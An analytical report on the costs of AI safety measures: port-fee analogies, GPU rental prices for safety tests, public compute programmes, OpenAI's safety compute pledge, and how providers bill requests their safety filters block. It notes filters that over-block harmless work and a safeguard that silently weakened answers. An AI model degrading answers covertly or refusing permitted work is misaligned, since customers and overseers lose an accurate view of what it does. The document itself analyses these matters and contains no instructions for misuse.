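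Ohlenschlager and Gordiani (2012), in *EMSA Study on the Delivery of Ship-Generated Waste and Cargo Residues*, tried to find out for the European Maritime Safety Agency whether port fees affected how much waste ships delivered. They sent questionnaires to 50 ports and followed up the 40 replies with interviews. Across the 40 ports, deliveries of oily waste rose from 2004 to 2008 and deliveries of garbage rose from 2004 to 2009. Both then fell, which many ports attributed to the financial crisis. The researchers concluded that they couldn't separate the effect of the fee from a dozen other influences, including traffic, ship size, distance from the last port and how many waste companies a ship had to deal with. Some ports' figures also left out waste that private companies collected.

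The study's most encouraging evidence came from the Baltic, where reports of illegal oil discharges fell significantly after ports adopted a flat fee that covered all the costs, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. In a later summary for the Institute for European Environmental Policy, Øhlenschlæger, Newman and Farmer credited the fee with the reduction. The 2012 study, which Øhlenschlæger had also worked on, had not drawn that conclusion. The timing is consistent with the fee having worked, but illegal oil discharges also fell substantially in European waters generally, according to the European Commission, and many ports outside the Baltic used other fee systems. Better surveillance could account for much of the decline.

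Comparing kinds of waste also gives reason to doubt that price was the main influence. In the 2012 study, 34 of the 40 ports included garbage in some form of indirect fee, compared with 27 for oily waste. If price mattered most, ships should have delivered garbage more reliably. But the Commission estimated in 2018 that 7% to 34% of the garbage due for delivery never reached a port, compared with 2.5% of the oily waste from merchant ships. One likely reason is that aircraft and satellites can spot an oil slick much more easily than a few bags of rubbish. Fishing boats and small pleasure craft, which the 2000 directive exempted from the indirect fee, also produced about half the garbage.

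Sewage from cargo ships in the Baltic is the clearest case of a low price failing to change behaviour. All 15 Baltic ports in the 2012 study included sewage in their flat fee, so most ships could have delivered it at no extra charge. But *Transposition of the PRF Directive in European Ports* (2025), a University of Split study, cites research finding that only 0.5% of Baltic cargo ships discharged their waste water ashore. According to AFRY's *Waste Management Value Chain* (2021), cargo ships can legally discharge treated sewage and water from sinks and showers into the Baltic under certain conditions. The Split study also identifies delay in port as one of the most common reasons ships avoid handing over waste, and a ship that can legally empty its tanks at sea has little reason to wait for a truck, even at no extra charge.

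Fishing crews may respond more to price. In a survey for the Commission's assessment, nine of 18 respondents from the sector said disposal costs discouraged them from delivering waste. The sample is small, and the respondents would benefit from lower fees. The Commission also noted that most ports already covered fishing boats' ordinary waste through a monthly or yearly payment. When the Commission asked about a common method for calculating indirect fees, 13 of 20 respondents expected no significant increase in deliveries across the EU. The Commission said it couldn't quantify the effect of its proposals exactly.

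Later figures don't settle the matter. The Split study reports that EU ports handled about 250,000 cubic metres of sewage in 2023, whereas the Commission's assessment had put deliveries from merchant ships at 1,226,000 a year. The apparent 80% fall after the law strengthened the incentive probably reflects different counting methods, because the earlier figure relied on a model and data from 29 ports. The European Court of Auditors' *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025) found that governments often missed their targets for inspecting ships and that the data were insufficient to measure results. The European Union gave the Commission until 28 June 2026 to evaluate the directive, and that evaluation is the first place to look for a measured effect.

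For AI, the port evidence supports removing an extra charge where the benefit to other people is large and the cost of handling is modest, but it isn't enough to forecast how many customers would respond. The Baltic sewage case suggests a provider should look for delays and easy alternatives before it spends much on a discount.

### Small aircraft and air traffic charges

Aviation has clearer rules on this subject than shipping, but they provide little evidence of how charges affect pilots. The European Commission's 2006 regulation exempts aircraft under two metric tons, but it includes no figure for how many pilots a charge deters from using traffic services. The exemption is therefore better evidence that regulators feared this effect than that it occurred.

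The regulation shows how a charge could affect safety. Governments could exempt flights under visual rules, in which pilots navigate and avoid other aircraft mainly by looking out of the window. Flights under instrument rules, which depend more on air traffic control, normally incurred a charge if the aircraft weighed two tons or more. Where a government granted the exemption, the owner of a 2.5-ton aircraft could save money by flying visually. This might make little difference to safety in good weather, but in poor weather the saving could tempt a pilot to do without help from air traffic control.

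A researcher could use the two-ton limit as a test, comparing aircraft just below it, which paid no en route charge under either set of rules, with similar aircraft just above it. If the heavier aircraft flew visually more often in doubtful weather, and no such difference existed where visual flights also paid, the charge would be a likely cause. An AI provider that gives free monitoring to customers below a spending threshold could study that threshold in the same way.

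Where a government exempted visual flights from charges, the regulation also required the air traffic service to identify the cost of serving them separately. The service could base that figure on marginal cost and take account of the benefits to instrument flights. A controller who talks to a light aircraft also protects the airliner nearby, so it would be odd to attribute the whole cost to the light aircraft. Similarly, an AI provider that learns about new attacks from one customer's monitor can use that knowledge to protect other customers, so it could leave part of the monitor's cost out of that customer's bill.

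### Choosing a remedy

If the test shows that price is the obstacle, there are several ways to remove it. They differ mainly in who pays.

| Remedy | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Including the measure in the basic price | All the provider's customers | Some customers subsidise others without knowing it, and rivals can undercut the provider by leaving the measure out |
| A zero price | The provider's owners, or its other customers | Customers use too much, or the provider lets the quality slip |
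| A rebate on proof of use | The customer at first, then whoever funds the rebate | Most of the money may go to customers who would have used the measure anyway |
| A legal duty | Whoever has the duty | Sellers can raise prices, small customers struggle with fixed costs, and weak enforcement invites evasion |
| A levy on all users | Customers of every provider | The suppliers it funds have little reason to cut costs |

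Including a safety measure in the basic price works best when the measure is cheap. In the earlier coding example, a provider could include the Haiku 5.5 monitor for everyone and few customers would notice. If it included the Fable 5.2 monitor, some customers would move to a provider that charged less and didn't monitor. Ports in the EU have less of this problem because the directive requires competing EU ports to charge a flat fee too.

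How a provider spreads the cost matters to small customers. If it adds $20 a month to every account, a customer who spends $100 a month pays 20% more, while one who spends $100,000 pays 0.02% more. A percentage fee avoids this, but large customers may then pay for far more monitoring than they use. Ports usually base the flat fee on the size of the ship.

Customers also find it hard to judge a cost included in a larger price. In the Commission's consultation on port waste, 55 of 79 respondents agreed that the link between fees and actual costs was unclear. Many ports had hired outside companies to handle the waste and didn't have a detailed breakdown of the costs. An AI provider that includes a measure in its basic price should still publish what the measure costs per million tokens, so that customers can complain if the figure rises without explanation.

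A zero price needs a limit on quantity. PortNews reported that when the EU was negotiating its directive, European ports objected that ships could deliver unreasonable amounts of garbage for the same fee. The European Parliament and the Council added a cap on how much the fee covers, although according to Offshore Energy the ports still regretted that polluters wouldn't pay the full cost. The directive ties the cap to a ship's storage capacity, which roughly matches how much garbage the ship might need to deliver. An AI provider could similarly offer free monitoring for as many tokens as a customer buys from it. That would cover all of the customer's work with the provider's models, but wouldn't let the customer use the monitor as a free model for other jobs.

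Free disposal also gives ships less reason to reduce their waste. The directive therefore requires lower fees for ships whose design, equipment and operation produce less of it. Free monitoring similarly gives customers little reason to keep their logs short, so a provider might share the savings with customers who remove duplicates from their logs before sending them.

Rebates keep the cost visible and reward only customers who use the measure, but someone has to check the proof. In 2012 Belgian ports collected a deposit and refunded 70% of it to ships that could show they had delivered waste. Ohlenschlager and Gordiani pointed out that many ports elsewhere didn't issue receipts, for example where crews left garbage in a skip. For AI, a customer could easily produce a log showing that a monitor ran, but that wouldn't show that anyone acted on its alerts. A small customer may also lack the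 cash to pay first or the staff to claim the rebate. ICAO advises states to assess the good and bad effects case by case when an airport wants to use rebates to encourage particular technologies.

A legal duty formally removes the choice to skip the measure. A duty can raise the price, as in the earlier logging example, so it works better with a price limit or a free basic version. It also needs inspectors. A 2000 directive required ships to deliver their waste, but the Commission still found large quantities missing.

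A levy on all users resembles a higher basic price, except that customers can't avoid it by changing provider. It suits measures that protect everyone and that no single company has much reason to fund, such as free access for outside evaluators. The 2006 aviation regulation similarly allowed air navigation charges to help fund projects that assisted particular groups of users and improved shared infrastructure. The money has to be spent only on the measures it was raised for, or the levy becomes a tax. Suppliers would receive the money whether or not they were efficient, so whoever runs the fund should ask for competing bids and publish the cost of each log reviewed or test completed.

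These remedies can be combined, as in the port directive, which has a duty to deliver, a flat fee, a cap and a discount. The Split researchers asked port authorities, shipping companies and others to rate different fee systems against nine criteria. Flat fees scored highest for passenger ports and marinas, and prepayment with a refund scored highest for cargo and fishing ports. The ratings were opinions about what would work, not measurements of deliveries, and the best systems scored within 0.015 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Because these differences are so small, an AI provider would learn more by trying two remedies on comparable groups of customers than by copying the top-rated port system.

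## Renting out computing capacity

A customer who rents a GPU for a year can pay less than half as much per hour as one who needs the same chip for a two-week safety test. Ordinary contract terms can therefore make testing expensive even if the provider never meant to discourage it.

### Contracts and prices in late 2026

Cloud companies offer three main kinds of contract. With on-demand capacity, the customer starts and stops a machine at will and pays the list price while it runs. With reserved capacity, the customer commits to a term and pays whether or not the machine is in use. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that compares cloud prices, puts the discount for multi-year reservations at 25% to 50%. Interruptible capacity, often called "spot", costs less because the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Amazon also sells Capacity Blocks, short reservations with a fixed start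 date.

The 2026 prices below are in US dollars per GPU-hour and cover Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and its successors, the H200 and B200. They come from IntuitionLabs, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report on prices from the trading platform Ornn.

| Chip and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | Date |
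|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | March |
| H100, actual rentals from specialist GPU clouds | $2.74 | Mid-October |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | Mid-October |
| H100, on demand from Lambda, a specialist cloud | $3.99 | Autumn |
| H100, Amazon Capacity Block | $5.97 | Autumn |
| H100, on demand from Microsoft's Azure | $12.29 | Autumn |
| H200, market price | $4.56 | 7 September |
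| B200, market price | $6.75 | 7 September |

Advertised prices are a poor guide to what customers pay. In mid-October, H100s rented for 22% less than the median advertised price. Prices also vary by type of seller. IntuitionLabs cites median prices of $4.17 for on-demand H100s at specialist clouds and $7.89 at the largest general ones.

Supply was tight for most of the year. From January to October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, although chips normally lose value as they age.

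The shortage may have started to ease for small customers. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that contract prices for two of Nvidia's newest products, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that prices were still rising for large blocks of GPUs with fast networking, but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little. Many safety tests would fit in these smaller blocks.

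Prices can also jump just when developers need computing capacity for safety testing. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, reported that the spot price of a B200 GPU rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, coinciding with releases of leading models. One episode can't show that the releases caused the increase. But developers do much of their safety testing just before a release, so if prices do tend to rise around releases, testers will often pay peak prices.

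### A two-week test and a year-round service

Suppose a safety test needs 100 H100s for 14 days, or 33,600 GPU-hours. The team keeps the GPUs busy 80% of that time and spends the rest setting up and checking results between rounds. A commercial service uses 100 H100s all year and also keeps them busy 80% of the time.

Both customers can rent at $4.00 an hour on demand, $6.00 for a short reservation, $2.80 for a one-year reservation or $2.00 for interruptible capacity. Interruptions waste a quarter of the otherwise useful time, because the customer has to reload the model and repeat lost work. These are round numbers, and the interruptible price is an assumption. The table shows what each customer pays per useful hour.

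| Contract | Two-week test | Year-round service |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Short reservation | $7.50 | Not suitable |
| One-year reservation | $91.25 | $3.50 |
| Interruptible | $3.33, if it finishes in time | $3.33, for work that can wait |

The realistic choice for the test is between $5.00 and $7.50, which is 43% to 114% more than the service pays. A one-year reservation would cost less than on-demand rental only if the team ran more than 18 such tests a year.

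Interruptible capacity saves less money when the team has a deadline. If the GPUs are available only half the time, the team will have completed 37.5% of its test after two weeks. Doing the rest on extra on-demand machines would bring its average cost to $4.38 per useful hour, a saving of only an eighth. Providers also reclaim interruptible machines when demand is high, which may be just before a major release.

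Some of the on-demand premium covers the cost of unrented GPUs. A provider that earns $2.80 an hour from a reserved GPU has to charge $4.00 an hour on demand to earn the same from a GPU that is unrented 30% of the time. When chips are scarce, though, on-demand GPUs are rarely unrented, so the same premium mostly reflects scarcity. A buyer can check whether the premium follows cost by asking what share of its on-demand hours the provider sells.

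Testers could pay closer to the commercial price by sharing a reservation. If 20 tests a year used the same 100 GPUs in turn, each would cost about $4.56 per useful hour. Renting out the empty weeks as interruptible capacity would cut that to about $3.80. However, tests cluster before releases, so several teams may want the same two weeks. A provider could run the shared reservation itself and charge less to teams with flexible start dates.

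Teams can also save by renting older chips, since a small monitor or a test of a small open model doesn't need the newest hardware. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median on-demand price in November was $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023. Each group mixes powerful and modest chips, so the gap overstates what any particular team would save.

### What safer hosting costs

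Some tests involve an unreleased model or dangerous material and need more protection than an ordinary rented server provides. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use, so the cloud company can't read it. Developers can use it to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) when the model runs on someone else's machines.

The slowdown is small if the system is well configured. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100s processed 4% to 8% less text per second in confidential mode, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs on a single machine with confidential mode on and off, and measured a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and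 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Energy use and usable memory didn't change. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure.

Asad and Grunseid trace the loss to two sources. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU takes slightly longer, a fixed delay that matters less when the GPU handles many requests at once. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also takes time, so models spread over several chips can lose more. If safety tests send requests in small batches, the fixed delay may slow them more than it slows steady commercial traffic. They may also switch between versions of a model, and earlier research cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that switching models took longer in confidential mode.

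These percentages measure performance, and a provider's surcharge can be quite different. At $4.00 an hour, a 3% slowdown raises the cost of what was an hour's work to $4.12, and a 40% slowdown raises it to $6.67. A customer who pays by the hour already bears this cost because the job takes longer, so a surcharge for the slowdown would make them pay for it twice. A provider that bills by the token bears the slowdown itself, so a surcharge of about 3% would reflect cost. A much higher surcharge needs another justification, such as staff to maintain the system or a shortage of suitable machines, but not poor configuration by the provider.

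The extra cost of a dedicated machine, which no other customer may share, comes from the capacity left unused. If an evaluator needs only five GPUs on an eight-GPU server, the other three stand idle, so it is reasonable to charge for all eight. That makes each GPU in use 60% more expensive. An evaluator who needs all eight leaves none idle, so a further charge for exclusive use would be hard to defend.

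Physical security is mostly a fixed cost. If guards and locked enclosures cost $500,000 a year, they add 57 cents to every GPU-hour at a site with 100 GPUs running all year, but less than a cent at a site with 10,000. Small secure sites for evaluators will therefore be expensive unless they share a building with other customers. Commercial customers want this protection too. When Musk asked for GPUs to rent in December, one of his conditions was good physical security. If a provider has built a secure site mainly for its own models or large customers, evaluators should pay for security only in proportion to their use.

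### What a scarce hour is worth

Companies that give computing time to safety researchers can value the gift in very different ways. Suppose electricity and cooling for an H100 cost 12 cents an hour, and a company donates 100,000 GPU-hours. The electricity and cooling cost $12,000. The same hours would have brought in $274,000 at the mid-October price for actual rentals, or $1.2 million at Azure's list price.

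If a company donates GPU time that paying customers are waiting for, economists would measure the cost as the rent the company gives up. This is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use. Electricity doesn't add to the loss because the chips would have used about as much either way. If the GPUs would otherwise have stood idle, the donation costs only the electricity. The list price overstates the cost in both cases, unless the waiting customers would have paid it.

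An AI developer may earn more from an hour of computing than the chip's rental price, since it sells the output of its own models. But if it can rent a replacement GPU, giving an hour to safety research costs it no more than that rent. In December, Musk sought a similar swap, running the Grok models for customers on rented chips so that more of the company's own supercomputer, Colossus 2, could go to training. He insisted on machines already online. When none are available, an hour of safety research displaces training or paying customers and can cost the developer well above the market rent.

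If a developer gives each team a fixed dollar budget and charges it market rent for computing, a safety team loses computing time whenever rents rise. A team using B200s would have lost 55% of its hours between January and October. Budgeting in GPU-hours prevents this loss, but gives the team no reason to release hours it doesn't need. The developer could let the team exchange unused hours for a guaranteed block later, perhaps just before the next release.

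### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In the best-documented promise of this kind, OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would give its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received that allocation and got far less, through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter.

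Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. In a public statement quoted by Wccftech, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His statement supports the anonymous accounts but gives no amounts. OpenAI later said that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company and that the company was still upholding it. Outsiders would need a record of the computing hours to check this.

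One of Fortune's sources said the team was never told how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The differences are large at a fast-growing company, such as a developer that has 10,000 GPUs when it makes such a pledge and doubles its fleet every year.

| Reading of the pledge | GPUs for safety in year 1 | GPUs for safety in year 4 | Share of all computing over four years |
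|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original fleet each year | 500 | 500 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the original fleet each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the current fleet each year | 2,000 | 16,000 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the promise gives safety work 15 times as much computing as the least generous. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" suggests that the promise covers only the computing secured when it was made, so a developer could keep such a promise in full and still end up using a small share of its computing for safety work.

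A company's pledge of computing time for safety work is easier to check if it gives a number of hours per quarter on a named type of chip. The pledge should also define safety work, because a filter that runs on every customer request could otherwise use up the whole allocation and leave none for research. It should specify who may take hours back and require the company to publish the hours used. Otherwise, the company could go back on the pledge at a quarterly review without announcing it.

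### Public computing programmes

Governments also provide computing time to researchers and small firms, mostly free or at a discount. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines federal resources with contributions from companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) says NAIRR has over 25 private partners and has supported more than 800 projects since 2024. NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting programme. According to Bruch (2026), the award for running its operations centre is $35 million over five years.

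The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is publicly funded and runs on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. Its largest open route is free for universities, but businesses must pay part of their project's costs. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) caps donated computing at 70% of a small firm's eligible costs for a feasibility study and 35% of a medium-sized firm's costs for experimental development.

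The EU and participating countries fund the AI Factories, supercomputing centres with support staff. EuroHPC JU, which runs the programme, says in its *FAQs* that time awarded through its calls is free. Industrial access to LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is free for small AI firms, while other industrial users pay according to how much they use.

India's programme, IndiaAI, mostly subsidises capacity that private companies supply. According to NeGD (2025), a government technology agency, the government pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that firms building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products, pay nothing. The government's press office, PIB, gives a rate of ₹65 an hour, which is less than a dollar. But IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists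 a server with eight A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour in March 2026, or roughly ₹397 per GPU. Even after a 40% subsidy, that is more than three times the rate PIB gives.

| Programme | Price to the user | A route for smaller requests | Priority for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Free | Up to three months, with review within two weeks | First in the 2024 call, later part of one of six focus areas |
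| AIRR (UK) | Free, with a contribution from businesses on the largest route | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, or 20,000 for small and medium-sized firms | Separate access for the government's AI Security Institute |
| AI Factories (EU) | Free for researchers and small AI firms | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval in four working days | None in the general access rules |
| IndiaAI | Cost minus a subsidy of up to 40%, or 100% for foundation models | Automatic approval below 5,000 GPU-hours | None in the general access rules |

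Safety research now has lower priority in the American programme, the NAIRR Pilot, than it did at first. The pilot's first call put safe, secure and trustworthy AI ahead of every other subject and specifically included testing. A later call, reproduced by the grants website Granted AI, lists "interpretability, security and trust" as part of one of six focus areas. The first call also required all results to be open and publishable, which is awkward when a test finds that a model can help with cyberattacks.

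Priority in the UK depends on who is doing the work. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees the AI Security Institute its own share of AIRR, which the institute can use as it chooses. Outside researchers who apply to the open call compete under priorities such as fusion energy and medical research, and AI safety is not listed separately. Those working on safety may have a better chance of getting computing capacity through the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the institute, for which the UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits.

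At 33,600 GPU-hours, the two-week test fits the EU's Fast Lane Access to AI factories if a small firm runs it. In the UK, it is too big for the two smaller routes described in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and too small for the open call, which starts at 50,000 hours. In India, it would go to a committee. IndiaAI takes such requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next, so a team could wait from two weeks to almost six, and the developer may have released the model by then.

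### Reserved hours or vouchers

A public programme can give safety researchers free hours on its own machines, or vouchers to spend with a cloud company of their choice. Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues for vouchers in *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). It found that IndiaAI's portal had just over 300 users and that only 15,114 of its roughly 40,000 GPUs were in use. It suggests slow approvals may be the reason. That is plausible, but other causes, such as the limited choice of chips, could also explain the figures. Britain has had the opposite problem, where Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that its route for start-ups received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours within three months.

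Vouchers suit irregular work because researchers can hold them until a test is due. They can also buy access to closed models, which evaluators can't run on free GPUs unless the developer hands over the weights. The Alignment Project also offers access credits through the AI Security Institute (AISI).

Vouchers lose value when rents rise. A $134,400 voucher pays for the two-week test at $4.00 an hour. If rents rose 35%, as they did for the H100 between January and October, the voucher would cover only 74% of the test. If chips are in short supply, a large voucher scheme would itself push rents up. Charges for moving data between clouds can also limit the choice of provider.

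Vouchers are not necessarily quicker either. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) let small and medium-sized firms apply for up to £400,000 in credits with approved providers. The government planned to select about 20 projects and accepted applications for one week in July. An evaluator who learned in September that a model needed testing would have had to wait for another round.

Free hours keep their value in a shortage, as long as the programme honours them. The UK's open call lets the government pause ordinary projects to make room for urgent national needs. This makes free hours less dependable for most users, but if pre-release safety tests counted as urgent, the programme could start them within days without keeping any GPUs idle.

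Vouchers seem the better choice for most safety work, provided that the programme approves evaluators in advance and lets them spend the credit at any time during the year. The programme could agree a price with several providers and issue the vouchers in GPU-hours on a named chip, so that a rise in rental prices wouldn't reduce the amount of testing a voucher covers. A smaller block of reserved hours would cover urgent work on open models and tests that need a secure public site.

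## Billing requests that a safety filter blocks

Customers who rent GPUs pay for every hour, whether or not they get anything useful from it. Those who pay by the token normally get an answer for their money, but if a safety filter blocks a request before the model generates any output, the provider has to decide whether to charge for it.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's filters check both requests and replies on its newer models, and most refusals have a category label. The charge for a refusal that arrives before any output depends on its category, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

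| Category | What triggers it | Charge before any output |
|---|---|---|
| "bio" | Possible help with biological harm | Normal price of the input |
| "frontier_llm" | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Normal price of the input |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply | Normal price of the input |
| "cyber" | Possible help with cyberattacks | None |
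| "general_harms" | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | None |
| No category | Refusals that fit none of the above | None |

If a filter stops a reply partway through, the customer pays for the input and for the output already sent, whatever the category. The rules don't yet mention Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. But Anthropic reroutes flagged requests on that model too, so the examples here assume the same rules apply.

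The timing of a refusal can affect the bill more than its length does. Suppose a security firm sends Fable 5.2 a 50,000-token program to check, which costs 40 cents at $8 per million input tokens. If the cyber filter stops the request before the first word of the reply, the firm pays nothing. If the filter acts one word later, the firm pays the 40 cents, and Anthropic advises discarding the partial reply. A provider with this rule earns more from a filter that reacts slightly late. Nothing suggests that Anthropic times its filters to earn more, but it could remove the incentive by waiving the input charge for late refusals in the free categories.

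Customers can arrange for another Claude model to take over a refused request, which Anthropic calls a fallback. They pay for the second attempt at the second model's price, on top of any charge for the refusal. Each model has its own cache, so switching also means paying for the second model to process and store the whole conversation again.

Anthropic gives customers a credit toward the cost of switching to another model after a refusal. Storing 50,000 tokens in a cache with Claude Opus 5, one of the permitted fallback models, normally costs about 31 cents. The credit reduces that to 2.5 cents, the price of reading them from an existing cache. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that the company's own software applies the credit automatically, but customers who write their own retry code have to claim it within five minutes and leave the prompt unchanged. Refusals in batches earn no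 credit, so a tester who uses batch processing for the 50% discount pays the full cost of switching.

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic tries to send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model. Without this, one flagged passage early in a long conversation could lead to a new charge at every turn.

### How the rules changed in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests refused before any output was generated, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 with unusually broad filters. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told customers that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger the filters, but that the billing changes would usually spare them the token costs. AiNews' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust based AI access* reported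 Anthropic's estimate that fallbacks would occur in under 5% of sessions.

The free period lasted 16 weeks. On 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests in the three categories marked in the table. It said it did this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and because it had measured few false positives (harmless requests that a filter blocks) in those categories. Anthropic says the list of categories may change as it keeps measuring.

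Anthropic also changed how refusals affect rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. In June, its *Refusals and fallback* stated that refusals before output didn't count towards these limits. By November they counted, even when Anthropic didn't charge for them.

The claim about false positives depends on what Anthropic intends to block. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The new filter still deliberately blocks work that could be used for good or harm, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request falls outside the area it intends to restrict. If a vaccine researcher's virology question triggers the filter, the block therefore doesn't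 count as a false positive, and the researcher has to pay for the refusal.

The other two billed categories protect Anthropic's business at least as directly as they protect the public. One enforces its commercial terms on competing models, and the other enforces its ban on reverse engineering. Ordinary developers can trigger the second by asking the model to fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers, a common prompting technique. Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model for these refusals, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt. A refusal also arrives as a technically successful response, so software that checks only for errors won't detect it, and a company could pay for thousands of refusals before anyone looked at the replies.

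Customers can at least see these refusals now. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguard against frontier AI development could make answers less effective without the customer's knowledge, as Willison described. Anthropic apologised in June and made the safeguard visible. While it was hidden, customers could have paid full price for a deliberately weakened answer and had no reason to dispute the bill.

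### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's guidance for developers explains what its filters do but not who pays for blocked requests. *Safety checks* says OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs further checks, and stop the reply before any text appears if those checks fail. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious requests can also lead to an error message or a temporary loss of access, and customers can appeal to regain access sooner. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells customers how to report a mistaken block but offers no refund.

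In an OpenAI forum thread, *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a user of the Sora video service reported losing credits for requests that the filter blocked before any video existed. One complaint can't establish OpenAI's general rule, but customers wouldn't have to guess if providers published how they bill blocked requests.

According to a copy of Google's billing FAQ hosted by Apidog, requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error are free but still count against the customer's quota. But a safety refusal isn't always an error. In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts at no charge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned about them and wrote a polite refusal, all of which was billed. Google may see this differently, but Anthropic's rules have a similar effect. Only refusals before output can be free, so customers pay the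 normal price for a refusal that the model itself writes. A provider could therefore turn free refusals into paid ones by relying less on a filter and more on the model's own judgement.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has the harshest rule. According to CostBench, in August 2026 it charged five cents for each request that it blocked before generation. At $1.25 per million tokens, the lower of the Grok prices CostBench lists, a 2,000-token request would otherwise cost a quarter of a cent. The fee is 20 times as much, so it can hardly be meant to recover the cost of reading the request.

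### What the rules cost a tester and a customer

Suppose a tester checks whether a filter works by sending 100,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each, and the filter blocks them all. A hospital group sends long patient records to be summarized, and the filter wrongly blocks 5,000 requests of 50,000 tokens each. Both customers use a model that costs $8 per million input tokens, and the filter blocks these requests before the model produces any output.

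| Billing rule | Tester pays | Hospital group pays |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for every refusal | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Charge for no refusals | $0 | $0 |
| Anthropic's rules, "bio" refusals | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Anthropic's rules, "cyber" refusals | $0 | $0 |
| A flat fee of five cents, as at xAI | $5,000 | $250 |

The hospital has a twentieth as many refusals as the tester but pays more for them, because its requests are longer. With a flat fee per refusal, the tester would pay more. Caching can reduce the hospital's bill considerably. If nine tenths of each request were cached input at 20 cents per million tokens, its 5,000 refusals would cost $245.

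Free refusals still count toward rate limits. If each customer can send up to 2 million input tokens a minute, the tester's refusals use 100 minutes of that allowance and the hospital's use 125. The hospital's retries also count toward the second model's limit. If that limit has been reached, Anthropic returns the refusal without trying the second model.

### How charging changes behaviour

A provider that charges for refusals earns money from its filter's mistakes. In the example, it would lose $2,000 in refusal charges by correcting the filter, although it would then earn more from the answers. A provider that doesn't charge has a better reason to make its filter accurate, but it can also save money by loosening the filter. It is less likely to do so if it worries about the harm that could result or about its legal liability.

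Customers whose requests are wrongly blocked can do little about the charge. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text that a customer never typed can trigger a block. The hospital could remove some records or switch to a provider with looser filters. A business that builds a product on Claude also pays for refusals that its own users trigger. Losing the answer usually matters more to these customers than the token charge, but the charge adds to their loss.

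Each 2,000-token attempt costs an attacker 1.6 cents. That could discourage someone who is merely curious, and it adds up over tens of millions of automated attempts, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on scale. A well-funded group would barely notice the $1,600 charge for 100,000 attempts. An attacker using a stolen account pays nothing, because the bill goes to the account's owner. Rate limits and account bans restrict attackers without charging customers whom the filter blocked by mistake.

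Anthropic hasn't published evidence that charging for blocked requests reduced attacks. It could test this by comparing the number of refusals before and after the 24 September change, in the three billed categories and in those that stayed free. If refusals fell only in the billed categories, the charge would be a likely reason. But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days before the change, so customers switching models may also have affected the numbers.

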